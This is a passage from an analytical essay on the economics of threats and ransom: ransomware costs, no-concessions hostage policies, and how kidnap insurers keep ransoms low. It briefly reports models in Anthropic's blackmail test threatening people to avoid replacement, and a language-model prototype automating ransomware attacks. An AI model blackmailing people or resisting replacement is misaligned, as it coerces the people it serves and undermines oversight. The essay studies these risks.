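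The cost per threat has much further to fall. Sardinian kidnappers held their surviving victims for 57 days on average, and had to feed and guard them. Attacks on large companies' computers have also taken a lot of work. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2019 ransomware was present in a victim's network for an average of 43 days before detection, while attackers looked for a way to reach the backups. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model carried out an entire attack for about $0.70 in computing fees. If that were the full cost of a threat, an attacker demanding $700 would break even when one victim in a thousand paid. It would then be profitable to attack smaller victims whom criminals once ignored.

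But each run costs $0.70, and some runs will fail before the attacker has anything to threaten. If only one in a hundred succeeded, each threat would cost $70 and the break-even rate would be 10 per cent. The agent's ability to break in therefore matters as much as the price of computing.

Threats could also become more common if opportunities for extortion are easier to find. In a second model in Selten's paper, the number of kidnappings depends on how many profitable opportunities exist and how likely someone is to notice them. A kidnapper has to find a rich family and study its habits, but an agent that reads a company's email as part of its job, as the models in Anthropic's blackmail test did, may come across leverage without looking for it.

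### Commitment and capture

Software could also make threats more credible. In Selten's formula, even a kidnapper with *a* close to 1 can take no more than half of *W* on average, because the danger grows only gradually as the family lowers its offer. Ryan and colleagues argue that a remote attacker has less reason to hold back than a kidnapper who would have to kill someone. They replaced Selten's probability with 1 − (*C*/*D*)^*a*, where *a* can be any positive number, so that an offer of nothing always ends the negotiation. If there is no chance of capture and the decryption key always works, the victim pays demands of up to *a*/(1 + *a*) of *W*. The fraction is the same as in Selten's model, but *a* can now exceed 1, and at *a* = 9 the attacker gets 90 per cent.

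A program that accepts only the exact amount would be even more extreme. Cartwright and colleagues observe that an attacker who allows no counter-offers can get close to the victim's full willingness to pay. With *W* at 9 and no capture, Selten's kidnapper gets 3 when *a* = 0.5, but the best demand for such a program would be nearly 9. This works only if the victim believes the program will not accept less. Agents that can read each other's source code could check this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues in which the ability to simulate another agent sometimes leaves the players worse off because it makes new threats possible.

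The threatener's promise has to be believable too. If a decryption key fails half the time, the best demand falls by half. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes helping agents cooperate by giving them access to commitment devices such as escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the other side delivers. But an escrow service that released a ransom only once the files opened would remove one of the victim's best reasons for refusing. Escrow may add little for ransomware, since professional gangs already have ways to appear both tough and reliable. It could make more difference to threats between agents that have never dealt with each other.

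Capture is harder to apply to an AI agent, because an agent cannot go to prison. If a person directs the agent, *X* is that person's punishment, which Cartwright and colleagues consider very unlikely for ransomware. An established company whose agent extorted a customer would be easier to find than ransomware criminals and have more to lose. If the agent acts on its own, the prospect of capture affects its behaviour only if capture would interfere with its goal or had lowered its reward in training. The models in Anthropic's test were due to be replaced the same day however they behaved, so *X* was close to zero for them, and by Selten's condition almost any credible threat was worth making.

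The cost per threat has changed most so far, and as it falls, the other two quantities matter more. With *c* at 0.01, *k* at zero and *D* at 10, a 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 100 adds 1 to the expected cost of each threat and raises the break-even rate from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining deterrence comes from the fear of capture. A developer who trains an agent for profit would have to include that penalty in the reward, or the agent would learn as if the break-even rate were still 0.1 per cent.

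## Refusing to pay: the case for no-concessions policies and the evidence

A threatener loses money when too few targets pay, so a target that never pays seems to protect both itself and others. Several governments have adopted a no-concessions policy, a declared rule of never meeting any demand from a hostage-taker, such as for money or the release of prisoners. Researchers have studied such policies since the early 1970s and still disagree about whether they deter kidnappers. There is much more agreement that hostages are more likely to die if their government refuses to deal.

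### What the argument assumes

The United States adopted its no-concessions policy without much planning. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's killer. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard his remarks in a broadcast and killed both Americans and a Belgian official within hours. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, recounts how Nixon's answer to a single question became general policy. Officials later defended the policy mainly as a deterrent.

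A no-concessions policy is meant to keep the share of targets who pay too low for kidnappers to break even. But it will stop kidnappers only if they know about it, believe it will be followed, and want the concessions it rules out.

Some kidnappers don't know US policy. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals took 18 of them, and Jenkins doubts that these kidnappers understood the policy. Others may not know whom they have caught. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015) describes gunmen in Nigeria who seized an Argentine engineer and confused "South America" with "American" when he tried to explain where he was from.

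Even kidnappers who know the policy have reasons to think a deal is possible. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing Americans held in Lebanon. The captors released some hostages and seized others, so they always had more to trade. The policy also binds only the American government. Families and companies may pay, and Washington has often let other governments make concessions to free Americans.

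Jenkins thinks the policy's most important weakness is that many kidnappers don't care about it. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminals after cash, took 118 of the 356 Americans, and criminals don't care whether the money comes from a government or a family. Political groups may want publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government. Refusing concessions doesn't deny them any of these, but it does deny them some political gains. In letters that Loertscher and Milton cite, Osama bin Laden urged his allies to trade French hostages for a withdrawal from Afghanistan or the release of prisoners, and to accept money only if talks stalled.

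An AI agent that learned to threaten through reward would differ from a kidnapper in two ways. A naive learner responds only to how often its threats have been rewarded, so declaring a no-concessions policy would not affect it until refusals had lowered its reward. But the agent would gain nothing from publicity unless its reward or goal made publicity valuable.

### Why governments break the pledge

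Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing hostage-takers' demands. In their game, the government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that a kidnapping attempt fails. Terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. If they capture someone, the government either concedes or refuses. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that the government makes its pledge without knowing how much harm refusal will do, because it doesn't yet know who the hostage will be. Refusal is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that it can be the best plan beforehand but the worse choice once someone has been captured.

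An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose kidnappers have ten opportunities a year. They spend 1 on each kidnapping and receive 20 if the government concedes. The government loses 6 when it concedes, counting the ransom and the harm the kidnappers will do with it. When it refuses, it loses 3 in most cases but 12 in one case in ten, such as the kidnapping of a minister or a bus full of schoolchildren.

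| Government's policy | Kidnappings per year | Yearly cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 10 | 60 |
| Concede only for the most valuable hostage | 10 | 33 |
| Always refuse, and kidnappers believe it | 0 | 0 |

Before any kidnapping, the government would choose always to refuse. But if kidnappers seize the minister anyway, it loses 12 by refusing and only 6 by conceding, so it concedes. Kidnappers who foresee this will not believe the pledge. One concession in ten kidnappings is enough to keep kidnapping profitable, because the kidnappers spend 10 on the ten kidnappings and gain 20 from the concession.

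In this example, never conceding leaves the government better off only if the policy prevents more than about 15 per cent of the kidnappings. If kidnappers ignored the policy and took all ten hostages, the government would lose 39, compared with 33 if it made the exception.

According to Sandler and Arce, the original analysis implies that refusal works only under four conditions. The pledge must be credible, the government must know its costs in advance, terrorists must gain only through concessions, and protection must be good enough to stop attempts from succeeding. They consider all four doubtful in practice. To make the pledge credible, a country would have to take the decision out of its leaders' hands, perhaps with a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding. Schelling's house buyer committed himself in a similar way with his bet. A program that could not concede would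 make the pledge credible more easily, if training or code could really lock in its behaviour.

Governments have often behaved as the model predicts. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but in 1974 it was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists held at Maalot. Germany, France and Italy paid millions in ransoms shortly after joining a 2013 pledge by the G8 countries not to pay terrorists, according to *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024). Public opinion may add to the pressure to concede. Although 301 Americans in a survey tended to agree that the government should never concede (an average of about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7), support for conceding rose in further studies when the researchers told people about its benefits. News reports about a particular hostage probably have a similar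 effect.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best-known evidence for refusal comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. France, Germany and Italy, among others, belong to both of the last two groups. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won a concession in each group.

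| Nationality of hostages | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a Poisson changepoint model. It treats the number of kidnappings each month as random variation around an underlying rate, and looks for dates when that rate shifted, as it might when a war begins. This let them estimate how past concessions affected later kidnappings without mistaking every wartime surge for a response to ransoms. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period from 1978.

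Similarly, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), an earlier study by two members of the team, compared the effects of concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that past concessions contributed most to new kidnappings.

Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They analysed 1,448 kidnappings, aircraft hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Authorities negotiated in about 33 per cent of cases, and terrorists won at least part of their demands in 16 per cent. The researchers measured terrorism in each country and year as the logarithm of one plus the total number of events, deaths and hostages. They related this index to the share of cases in which authorities negotiated, controlling for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year.

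A 1 per cent rise in the negotiation rate went with a 0.72 per cent rise in the index. Because the index is a logarithm, the underlying total of events, deaths and hostages rose by only about 0.3 per cent. The same rise in the rate of successful negotiations, in which terrorists got something, went with a 0.37 per cent rise in the index. This difference is weak evidence for Arin and colleagues' inference that talking without conceding is even worse than conceding, because it arises mainly from concessions being half as common as negotiations. In their estimates, going from never negotiating to always negotiating raises the index by 0.98, and going from never conceding to always conceding raises it by 1.04. A better argument for their view is that the concession rate no longer mattered once they included both rates in the same analysis.

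Their method would also leave out a policy that deterred every attack, because a country with no hostage-taking in a given year has no negotiation rate for that year. Only 603 of the 3,500 combinations of country and year had a rate. The average also covers large differences between countries. In monthly data, terrorism rose after more negotiation in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

### Do kidnappers choose hostages by nationality?

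If refusing to pay protects a country's citizens, kidnappers should prefer people from countries that pay. Loertscher and Milton looked for this preference among 1,485 Westerners whom militants, pirates and other groups kidnapped between 2001 and 2015. They reasoned that if jihadist groups had learned which governments paid, kidnappings of those nationalities should have grown faster than those of Westerners in general. They found no clear sign of faster growth, and French cases showed no discernible increase despite France's reputation for paying.

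Nationality did make a large difference to what happened afterwards. The table covers the six countries with the most victims.

| Nationality | People taken by all groups | Share released by jihadist groups |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 230 | 85% |
| United States | 168 | 16% |
| Italy | 154 | 81% |
| Britain | 149 | 24% |
| France | 136 | 69% |
| Germany | 123 | 50% |

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. The report attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

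### Why the studies disagree

Kidnappings of foreigners are so rare that chance can hide a policy's effect. Kidnappers took about eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016. If these cases had been independent, the yearly total would have varied between about 3 and 14 by chance alone. If a policy cut the average from eight to six, researchers would need about 14 years of data with the policy and 14 without it before the difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

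Real kidnappings also come in bursts. In 2014, Islamic State seized 77 Turkish truck drivers and consulate workers in two incidents, almost a fifth of all the jihadists' victims in Loertscher and Milton's data. Loertscher and Milton mostly counted people, whereas Brandt and colleagues counted incidents, so a large kidnapping has far more weight in Loertscher and Milton's study.

It is also hard to know who paid. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for hostages from the ten countries with a reputation for paying. Jenkins suggests that other governments' concessions and the secret arms sales to Iran may explain this. *Paying terrorist ransoms*, a review of 20 countries, found that public statements and private practice often differed. Sorting countries by declared policy will therefore put some in the wrong group, which tends to hide any effect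 of the policies. Even after 2001, kidnappers won concessions in about one American case in ten, compared with about one in four for the ten countries. If kidnappers can profit when one hostage in twenty brings a concession, neither rate is low enough to stop them.

Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret because, as Loertscher and Milton acknowledge, nobody knows how many people of each nationality kidnappers could have reached. If 40,000 Americans and 10,000 French people had spent time in the dangerous areas, New America's counts would mean that kidnappers took about 6 Americans and 14 French people per thousand, and refusing to pay would look effective. It would look useless if the French had been the larger group.

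Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by following each group of countries over time. They claim that kidnappers would have taken even more Americans if the United States had conceded more often, not that refusal would make Americans safer than other nationalities. They also expected kidnappings to continue because terrorists want publicity as well as concessions. This is compatible with America's place at the top of New America's list. However, a terrorist group that gains territory may both win more concessions and kidnap more people, so a rise in kidnappings after concessions does not prove that the concessions caused it.

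Much of the evidence could also be reconciled if kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can find, because they would then respond to the average compliance rate across all their hostages. Americans and Britons made up about 31 per cent of New America's cases. If the other hostages brought a payment half the time and Americans and Britons never did, kidnappers would still collect for about 35 per cent of their hostages. Refusal by two countries would then do little for their own citizens, while payments for other hostages would encourage kidnappings of every nationality. Loertscher and Milton allow for this when they say that ransoms might lead groups to expand their operations more broadly. An automated threatener that sent the same demand to thousands of targets would have the same reason to ignore a few firm refusers.

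Jenkins judges the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. That seems right, because a large ransom shows potential kidnappers that kidnapping can be profitable, while other kidnappers may attribute a refusal to bad luck or suspect a secret deal.

In *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, Liu and Eisner (2024) distinguish whether an insurgent group kidnaps at all from how many kidnappings it carries out. A no-concessions policy could affect one without the other. It might, for example, discourage a new group from building hideouts and training guards but do little to stop a group that already has them.

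### Moving on to other targets

Refusal may also lead kidnappers to target someone else. Argentina's government took a hard line when urban guerrillas began kidnapping in the early 1970s, and the guerrillas turned to company executives. They first demanded that companies give food to the poor, which protected the guerrillas' image, but by 1972 they were asking for cash. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Foreign companies brought expatriate staff home, but the kidnappers then seized local employees, for whom the companies felt just as responsible.

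The guerrillas persisted because kidnapping was lucrative. According to Jenkins, the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's guerrillas could raise that much from one kidnapping. The government's refusal had protected officials, but the guerrillas still had other targets, who usually paid.

Sandler and Arce note that terrorists substituted kidnapping for hijacking aircraft when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. Arin and colleagues found no sign that refusing to negotiate over hostages led to more bombings or armed attacks, or that one country's negotiations affected terrorism elsewhere. But their country-level figures could not have shown the change in Argentina, where guerrillas switched targets within the country and kept using the same method.

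The danger of displacement depends on how easily a threatener can find another victim who will pay. To switch victims, Argentina's guerrillas had to learn a new target's habits and plan another abduction, whereas a software agent might only have to change the address on a message.

### Why capture seems to matter more

Brazil and Uruguay are a natural comparison because guerrillas used similar methods in both countries but the governments responded differently. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. It gave in again when guerrillas kidnapped the Japanese consul general in February 1970. The number of prisoners released then rose to 40 for the German ambassador in June and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized in December. This looks like strong evidence that concessions encourage repeat kidnappings and larger demands.

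In July 1970 the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American adviser to Uruguay's police, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The government refused to negotiate, and the Tupamaros killed him. The kidnappings continued, and in January 1971 the Tupamaros took the British ambassador. They freed him after eight months although the government had released no prisoners in exchange, which many people saw as a victory for refusal. The Tupamaros said they no longer needed a hostage because 106 of their comrades had just escaped from prison. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that there had also been a secret payment of £42,000.

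In both countries and in Argentina, kidnappings declined only after the security forces had broken the groups responsible. Brazil's guerrillas were defeated even though they had won every major negotiation. Across these cases and later ones in Europe, Jenkins found that capturing kidnappers and destroying their organisations reduced kidnapping more than any policy on concessions did. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* adds that the decline in Latin America reinforced the belief that refusal had worked, because governments were taking a harder line at the same time.

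The Latin American cases can't show how well capturing kidnappers would work within the law, because the security forces used torture, arbitrary arrest and, in Uruguay, death squads, methods Jenkins does not endorse. The United States is a better example. Families there have long paid ransoms, often with help from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). After the kidnapping and death of Charles Lindbergh's infant son in 1932, kidnapping across state lines became a federal crime and penalties rose. The FBI used communications with kidnappers to identify them, and arrest rates approached 100 per cent. Professional criminals gave up kidnapping as too risky, even though families continued to pay.

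In terms of Selten's model, the ransom stayed high, but capture became so likely that kidnapping was no longer profitable. Negotiation may even have helped, since every message gave investigators something to trace. A ban on all contact with kidnappers would have removed that source of information.

Capturing kidnappers works partly by deterring others and partly by removing those who are caught, and one effect can occur without the other. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not curb kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Yet a group that has lost most of its members can't kidnap many people, however little its members fear death. The difference matters for AI agents because software is easy to copy. Shutting down one copy of an agent would remove very little of the threat if its operator could start another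 the same day.

### The cost to people already held

In March 2013, militants in Syria kidnapped two aid workers travelling together, Federico Motka, an Italian, and David Haines, a Briton. They held both men in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014, and Islamic State beheaded Haines four months later. According to press accounts that Loertscher and Milton cite, the main difference between the two men was their nationality.

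The wider figures are consistent with this account. In Loertscher and Milton's data, jihadist groups executed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. New America reports that these groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. Of the 90 Western hostages murdered by captors of all kinds, 41 were American and 14 were British.

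Policy is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Jihadists had particular reasons to hate the countries that led the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, whereas other kidnappers killed 6 per cent of theirs, although the British government had the same policy towards both. But jihadist groups also regarded France as an enemy and still released most of their French hostages.

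France hardened its approach in 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue an aid worker. President Nicolas Sarkozy promised fewer ransoms and more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that raid. Some of the hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so refusing ransoms was not the only cause. Hostages were killed in 20 per cent of attempts to free them from jihadists. In 2014, Pierre Korkie, a South African, died in an American raid in Yemen hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000.

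A rough calculation shows that refusing to pay could lead to more hostage deaths than conceding. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people from a country that refuses. On the estimates by Brandt and colleagues, they would take 164 to 187 if it conceded. If kidnappers executed 12 per cent of hostages when the country conceded, 20 to 22 people would die. If refusal raised the execution rate to 47 per cent, 47 of the original 100 would die. Refusal would save lives overall only if it accounted for no more than about 8 to 10 points of the 35-point gap between the two execution rates, with hostility and other causes accounting for the rest.

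This calculation leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransoms. The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry* cites the security expert Wolfram Lacher, who considers ransoms the most important factor in the growth of al-Qaeda's North African branch in northern Mali. More systematic evidence is mixed. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a study of how attacks by two West African jihadist groups changed after ransom payments between 2017 and 2023. Attacks increased after some payments but not others, and there were too few payments to generalise. The three case studies in *Paying terrorist ransoms* also showed no consistent relationship. Denying terrorists money may still be a better reason for refusal than deterrence, since it doesn't depend on kidnappers knowing about the policy or believing it. But it justifies refusal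 only where the ransom would fund serious further harm, and a government has to weigh that harm against the much more certain danger to the hostage.

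## How ransom insurance keeps demands low

Many companies that send staff to dangerous places buy insurance that repays ransoms, and they negotiate and pay if someone is kidnapped. Few rely on refusing to pay. Insured ransoms are usually modest, largely because insurers control how their customers bargain. Insurance could otherwise encourage kidnapping, because an insured family has more money to hand over and less reason to haggle, and a firm that will get its money back may spend less on guards.

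The worry is still serious. Insurers call it moral hazard when insured people become careless. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019), a legal study, instead examines strangers who pursue the insurer's money, and some of its best evidence comes from lawsuits against company directors. Firms incorporated in New York have to disclose what they pay for directors' liability insurance. Firms that paid higher premiums faced more lawsuits everywhere, but the link was stronger for New York firms. The researchers estimated that disclosure in every state would have increased securities class actions by 12 to 19 per cent.

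Kidnappers, like lawyers, may consider whether an insurer will pay. In 1986, a gang in Ireland seized Jennifer Guinness, a banker's wife, and demanded $2.6 million. The authorities reported that the gang expected an insurer to pay. According to The New York Review of Books, the outcry led to talk of a Europe-wide ban on kidnap insurance.

### When a family should insure

*Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes* (Fink and Pingle, 2014) models a self-interested kidnapper and a self-interested family who fully know each other's position. The family is risk-averse, meaning it will pay more than its average loss to avoid the chance of a ruinous one. If buying cover doesn't change the risk of kidnapping, the family should insure fully. If cover raises the risk, the family should insure only partly, or not at all if the rise is large enough.

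Suppose a family owns $200,000 and has a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay a $150,000 ransom. Its average loss is $1,500 a year. Under a common model of risk aversion, in which each halving of wealth hurts equally, the family would pay up to about $2,750 a year for full cover. An insurer can break even at $1,500, so both can gain from a price in between. But if being insured doubled the risk, the insurer would have to charge $3,000 to break even, and the family would be better off without a policy.

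Partial cover makes sense when the risk of kidnapping rises with the amount of cover. If a family has already insured nearly all of the ransom, insuring the last few thousand dollars relieves very little hardship but still makes the family a more attractive target, which raises the price of the whole policy.

Insurance could also save lives while encouraging kidnapping. Fink and Pingle point out that insured families can buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, so deaths may fall as long as kidnappings don't increase too much.

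In the model, the kidnapper knows whether the family has insurance. Real insurers work hard to keep kidnappers from finding out, and they do much more than repay ransoms.

### What the Lloyd's insurers added

Kidnap insurance began in 1932, after the Lindbergh kidnapping, and for decades insurers repaid whatever ransom the customer had agreed to pay. In the mid-1970s Julian Radcliffe, a London insurance broker, had the idea for Control Risks, a consultancy that would help policyholders avoid kidnappings and negotiate when one happened. The political economist Anja Shortland describes the system that grew from this in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017). The system is based at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where rival insurers follow common rules. It relies on ransom discipline, which means negotiating slowly and firmly so that settlements stay low and do not attract new kidnappers.

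A kidnapper's expected profit is the ransom multiplied by the chance of collecting it, minus the costs of the abduction, of holding the hostage and of possible punishment. The insurers' rules affect nearly all of these.

Secrecy keeps the ransom down. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* (2018) reports that employers are not allowed to tell staff about their cover, and that confirming a policy exists usually voids it. A hostage therefore can't reveal the policy under pressure, and kidnappers can't easily pick out insured victims. Negotiators also try to hide the firm's wealth. Shortland's *Held to ransom* (2019) explains that they prefer to let the family or a struggling subsidiary do the bargaining.

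The case of the *Leopard*, a Danish-owned ship that Somali pirates seized in 2011, shows how secrecy about an owner's wealth can keep demands low. The pirates had lowered their demand from $10 million to $6 million because the owner said he was nearly bankrupt. Then Danish media revealed that he was a multimillionaire, and the demand rose to $15 million and later $35 million. The crew came home after 839 days, for a ransom of $6.9 million.

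Insurers require security measures that make abductions more expensive for kidnappers and more likely to fail. They also vet applicants and charge less to those who hire guards or vary their route to work, which gives customers a reason to stay careful once insured.

A professional negotiator affects both the size of the ransom and how long the negotiation takes. The negotiator first checks that the caller holds a living hostage, then coaches a relative or colleague who talks to the kidnappers. It is essential to know what ransoms were recently paid in the area. An opening offer of $5,000 may be sensible where cases have settled at around $10,000, but it could insult the kidnappers and endanger the hostage where they have settled at around $100,000.

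The consultant must also stop the family from raising its offer in response to threats of violence. Raising the offer teaches the kidnappers to threaten again, much as reward teaches a learning agent to repeat an action. Shortland advises changing the subject, which is hard when a relative is begging for their life.

Finally, each new offer should add less than the one before. Kidnappers speak of "wringing the towel dry", and they take the shrinking raises as a sign that little money is left. The slow pace alone discourages some of them. Opportunists may take the hostage to a cash machine rather than risk capture by waiting weeks for a larger sum.

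### Sixteen days in Mexico

The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes one of Shortland's cases. Gunmen abducted the owner-manager of a Mexican company, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. His insurance policy provided a consultant, who made the hostage's brother the only point of contact. The consultant said of the threat that "we have yet to actually receive an ear", and said that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000.

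The brother offered $40,000 in cash and said the firm was short of money. He then raised the offer by smaller amounts each time. On the sixteenth day, the hostage's wife pawned her engagement and wedding rings, which brought the total to $99,814. The kidnappers accepted and released the hostage safely.

Shared information gave the consultant a target and a reason to doubt the threat. The rings and the odd final sum presumably helped persuade the kidnappers that the family had nothing more to give.

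A simplified version shows why shrinking raises end talks. Suppose holding the hostage cost $800 a day, and the brother made a new offer every four days. His first raise was $30,000, and each later raise was half the size of the one before.

| Day | Offer | Next raise | Cost of waiting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $3,200 |
| 4 | $70,000 | $15,000 | $3,200 |
| 8 | $85,000 | $7,500 | $3,200 |
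| 12 | $92,500 | $3,750 | $3,200 |
| 16 | $96,250 | $1,875 | $3,200 |

On day 16, waiting another four days would cost the kidnappers more than they would gain, so they should settle. Even if they waited forever, the offer would not exceed $100,000.

The real settlement might have left the kidnappers with very little. If planning and carrying out the abduction cost $60,000 and they held the hostage for 16 days at $800 a day, they made about $27,000. If one attempt in four failed and cost as much as the others, their average profit per attempt would be about $2,000. If the family had paid the full $1 million at once, the average would have been $690,000 at the same failure rate. Shortland says the final ransom should leave the kidnappers no profit, so that nobody is tempted to copy them.

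Left-wing guerrillas in Argentina kidnapped Jorge Born, an executive of the grain exporter Bunge & Born, and in 1975 they received $60 million, or about $275 million in 2018 money. The Economist says the money was for Jorge's release, after an undisclosed ransom for his brother Juan, while The New York Review of Books says it was for both brothers. The guerrillas had first asked for $100 million, so they got 60 per cent of their demand, compared with 10 per cent in the Mexican case.

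Jorge had negotiated the price himself while in captivity. He knew from the company's finances how much it could raise, and he badly wanted to go home. A consultant would have asked how little the kidnappers might accept. Even with a consultant, the guerrillas' demand would have been far above anything in Mexico, because they had a richer target and could point to a series of large ransoms.

Overpaying can also lead to another kidnapping. The New York Review of Books gives the example of the Hong Kong property tycoon Teddy Wang, who came home in 1983 after his wife paid $11 million. Kidnappers took him again in 1990, and although she paid $60 million, he never returned.

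### Why insurers don't just pay up

An oil company director, impatient with a negotiation, asked a consultant, "Why don't we just pay them a million?" He said the firm spilled more than that in a day. Paying may well have been the firm's cheapest choice. But Shortland explains in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) that most of the cost of an excessive ransom falls on later victims and their insurers.

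Insurers are also tempted to settle quickly. Suppose a quick settlement saves an insurer $50,000 in consultants' fees but adds $400,000 to the future ransoms that insurers collectively cover. One of 20 equal insurers would pay only $20,000 of that increase, so it would settle quickly. An insurer with the entire market would pay the full $400,000, so it would keep negotiating. Owners of AI agents that receive threats would face the same problem if each agent negotiated alone.

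When people impose costs on each other in this way, the two standard economic solutions are for them to merge into a single firm or for a government to set rules. Shortland argues that Lloyd's combines features of both. About 20 syndicates (groups of investors who underwrite policies together) compete for customers, but they issue standard contracts, follow the same procedure after a kidnapping and share information about cases.

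The syndicates enforce discipline through exclusion. Ordinary contracts can't do this, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a rival had overpaid. Lloyd's can expel a syndicate that breaks the rules, and an outsider lacks the information about past cases needed to price policies correctly. Consultants who negotiate badly also lose work.

Competition may be less intense than the number of syndicates suggests. Hiscox's *Kidnap and Ransom*, a page advertising its policies, puts the company's share of the industry's premiums at more than half. In the example above, an insurer with half the market would bear $200,000 of the future cost and would hold out in its own interest. Some of the discipline may therefore come from having one very large insurer rather than from the threat of expulsion.

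Shared information also helps kidnappers. In *Kidnap*, her 2019 book on the trade, Shortland says that insurers remember which gangs release hostages after payment and which murder them. A gang with a good record can expect the next family to trust it. The system thus makes ransoms smaller but more certain. If ransoms rose, that certainty would make kidnapping very attractive, so the system works only if they stay low.

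### How good the results are

Shortland reports that 97.5 per cent of hostages covered by the system come home alive. According to The Economist, she estimates that people kidnapped for money have a 9 per cent risk of dying during negotiations if they are uninsured and a 2 per cent risk if they are insured. If insurance caused that whole difference, there would have to be more than four and a half times as many kidnappings before it led to more deaths than it prevented.

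Insurance probably did not cause the whole difference between insured and uninsured cases. Insured hostages tend to work for large organisations that can pay, and their kidnappers may be more professional. Foreigners, who are more likely to be insured, make up only 2 to 6 per cent of kidnapping victims, depending on the region. A comparison between insured executives and local shopkeepers would partly reflect how differently kidnappers treat rich and poor victims.

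The evidence on prices is also only suggestive. For many years pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within about a week for around $10,000, which is what ransom discipline should produce. By contrast, Shortland traces the surge of piracy in Somalia to a few large ransoms paid by impatient shipowners and inexperienced governments. Somali pirates' average ransom doubled between 2009 and 2011, and the attacks stopped only after a costly effort to protect shipping. So the system can fail quickly when a few people inside or outside it overpay.

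Nearly all of this evidence comes from people in the business. *Kidnap* draws on extensive interviews with insurers, security consultants, employers, families and negotiators on both sides, and on the transcript of one pirate negotiation. These people know things that no public record contains, and Shortland told King's College London that the subjects she studies usually lack comprehensive or reliable statistics. But insurers and consultants have an interest in describing their service as safe, cheap and good for everyone. They are also most likely to talk about successful cases, such as the Mexican one. Their account of how they negotiate therefore deserves more trust than their figures for how much good it does.

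Insurers don't aim to end kidnapping, either, since nobody would buy kidnap insurance if there were no kidnappers. In *How Crime Shapes Insurance and Insurance Shapes Crime*, Baker and Shortland (2023) studied five insured crimes, including kidnapping, and concluded that insurers tolerate some crime because it is profitable.

### Paying in advance

Insurers save the most money when a kidnapping never happens, and one way to prevent kidnappings is to pay the people who would otherwise commit them. In much of the world, a chieftain, militia, rebel movement or mafia holds the real power in an area, and local people often pay these groups a regular fee to be left alone. Shortland says a foreign firm is better off doing the same if it knows who poses the danger.

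A firm can't openly sign a contract with a rebel army. Its government may forbid the payments, and its shareholders would be horrified. Insurers therefore put customers in touch with security consultants, who might recommend a particular hotel, taxi company or team of guards, or suggest funding a community project. The advice can look entirely innocent, but some of the money spent following it reaches whoever controls the area.

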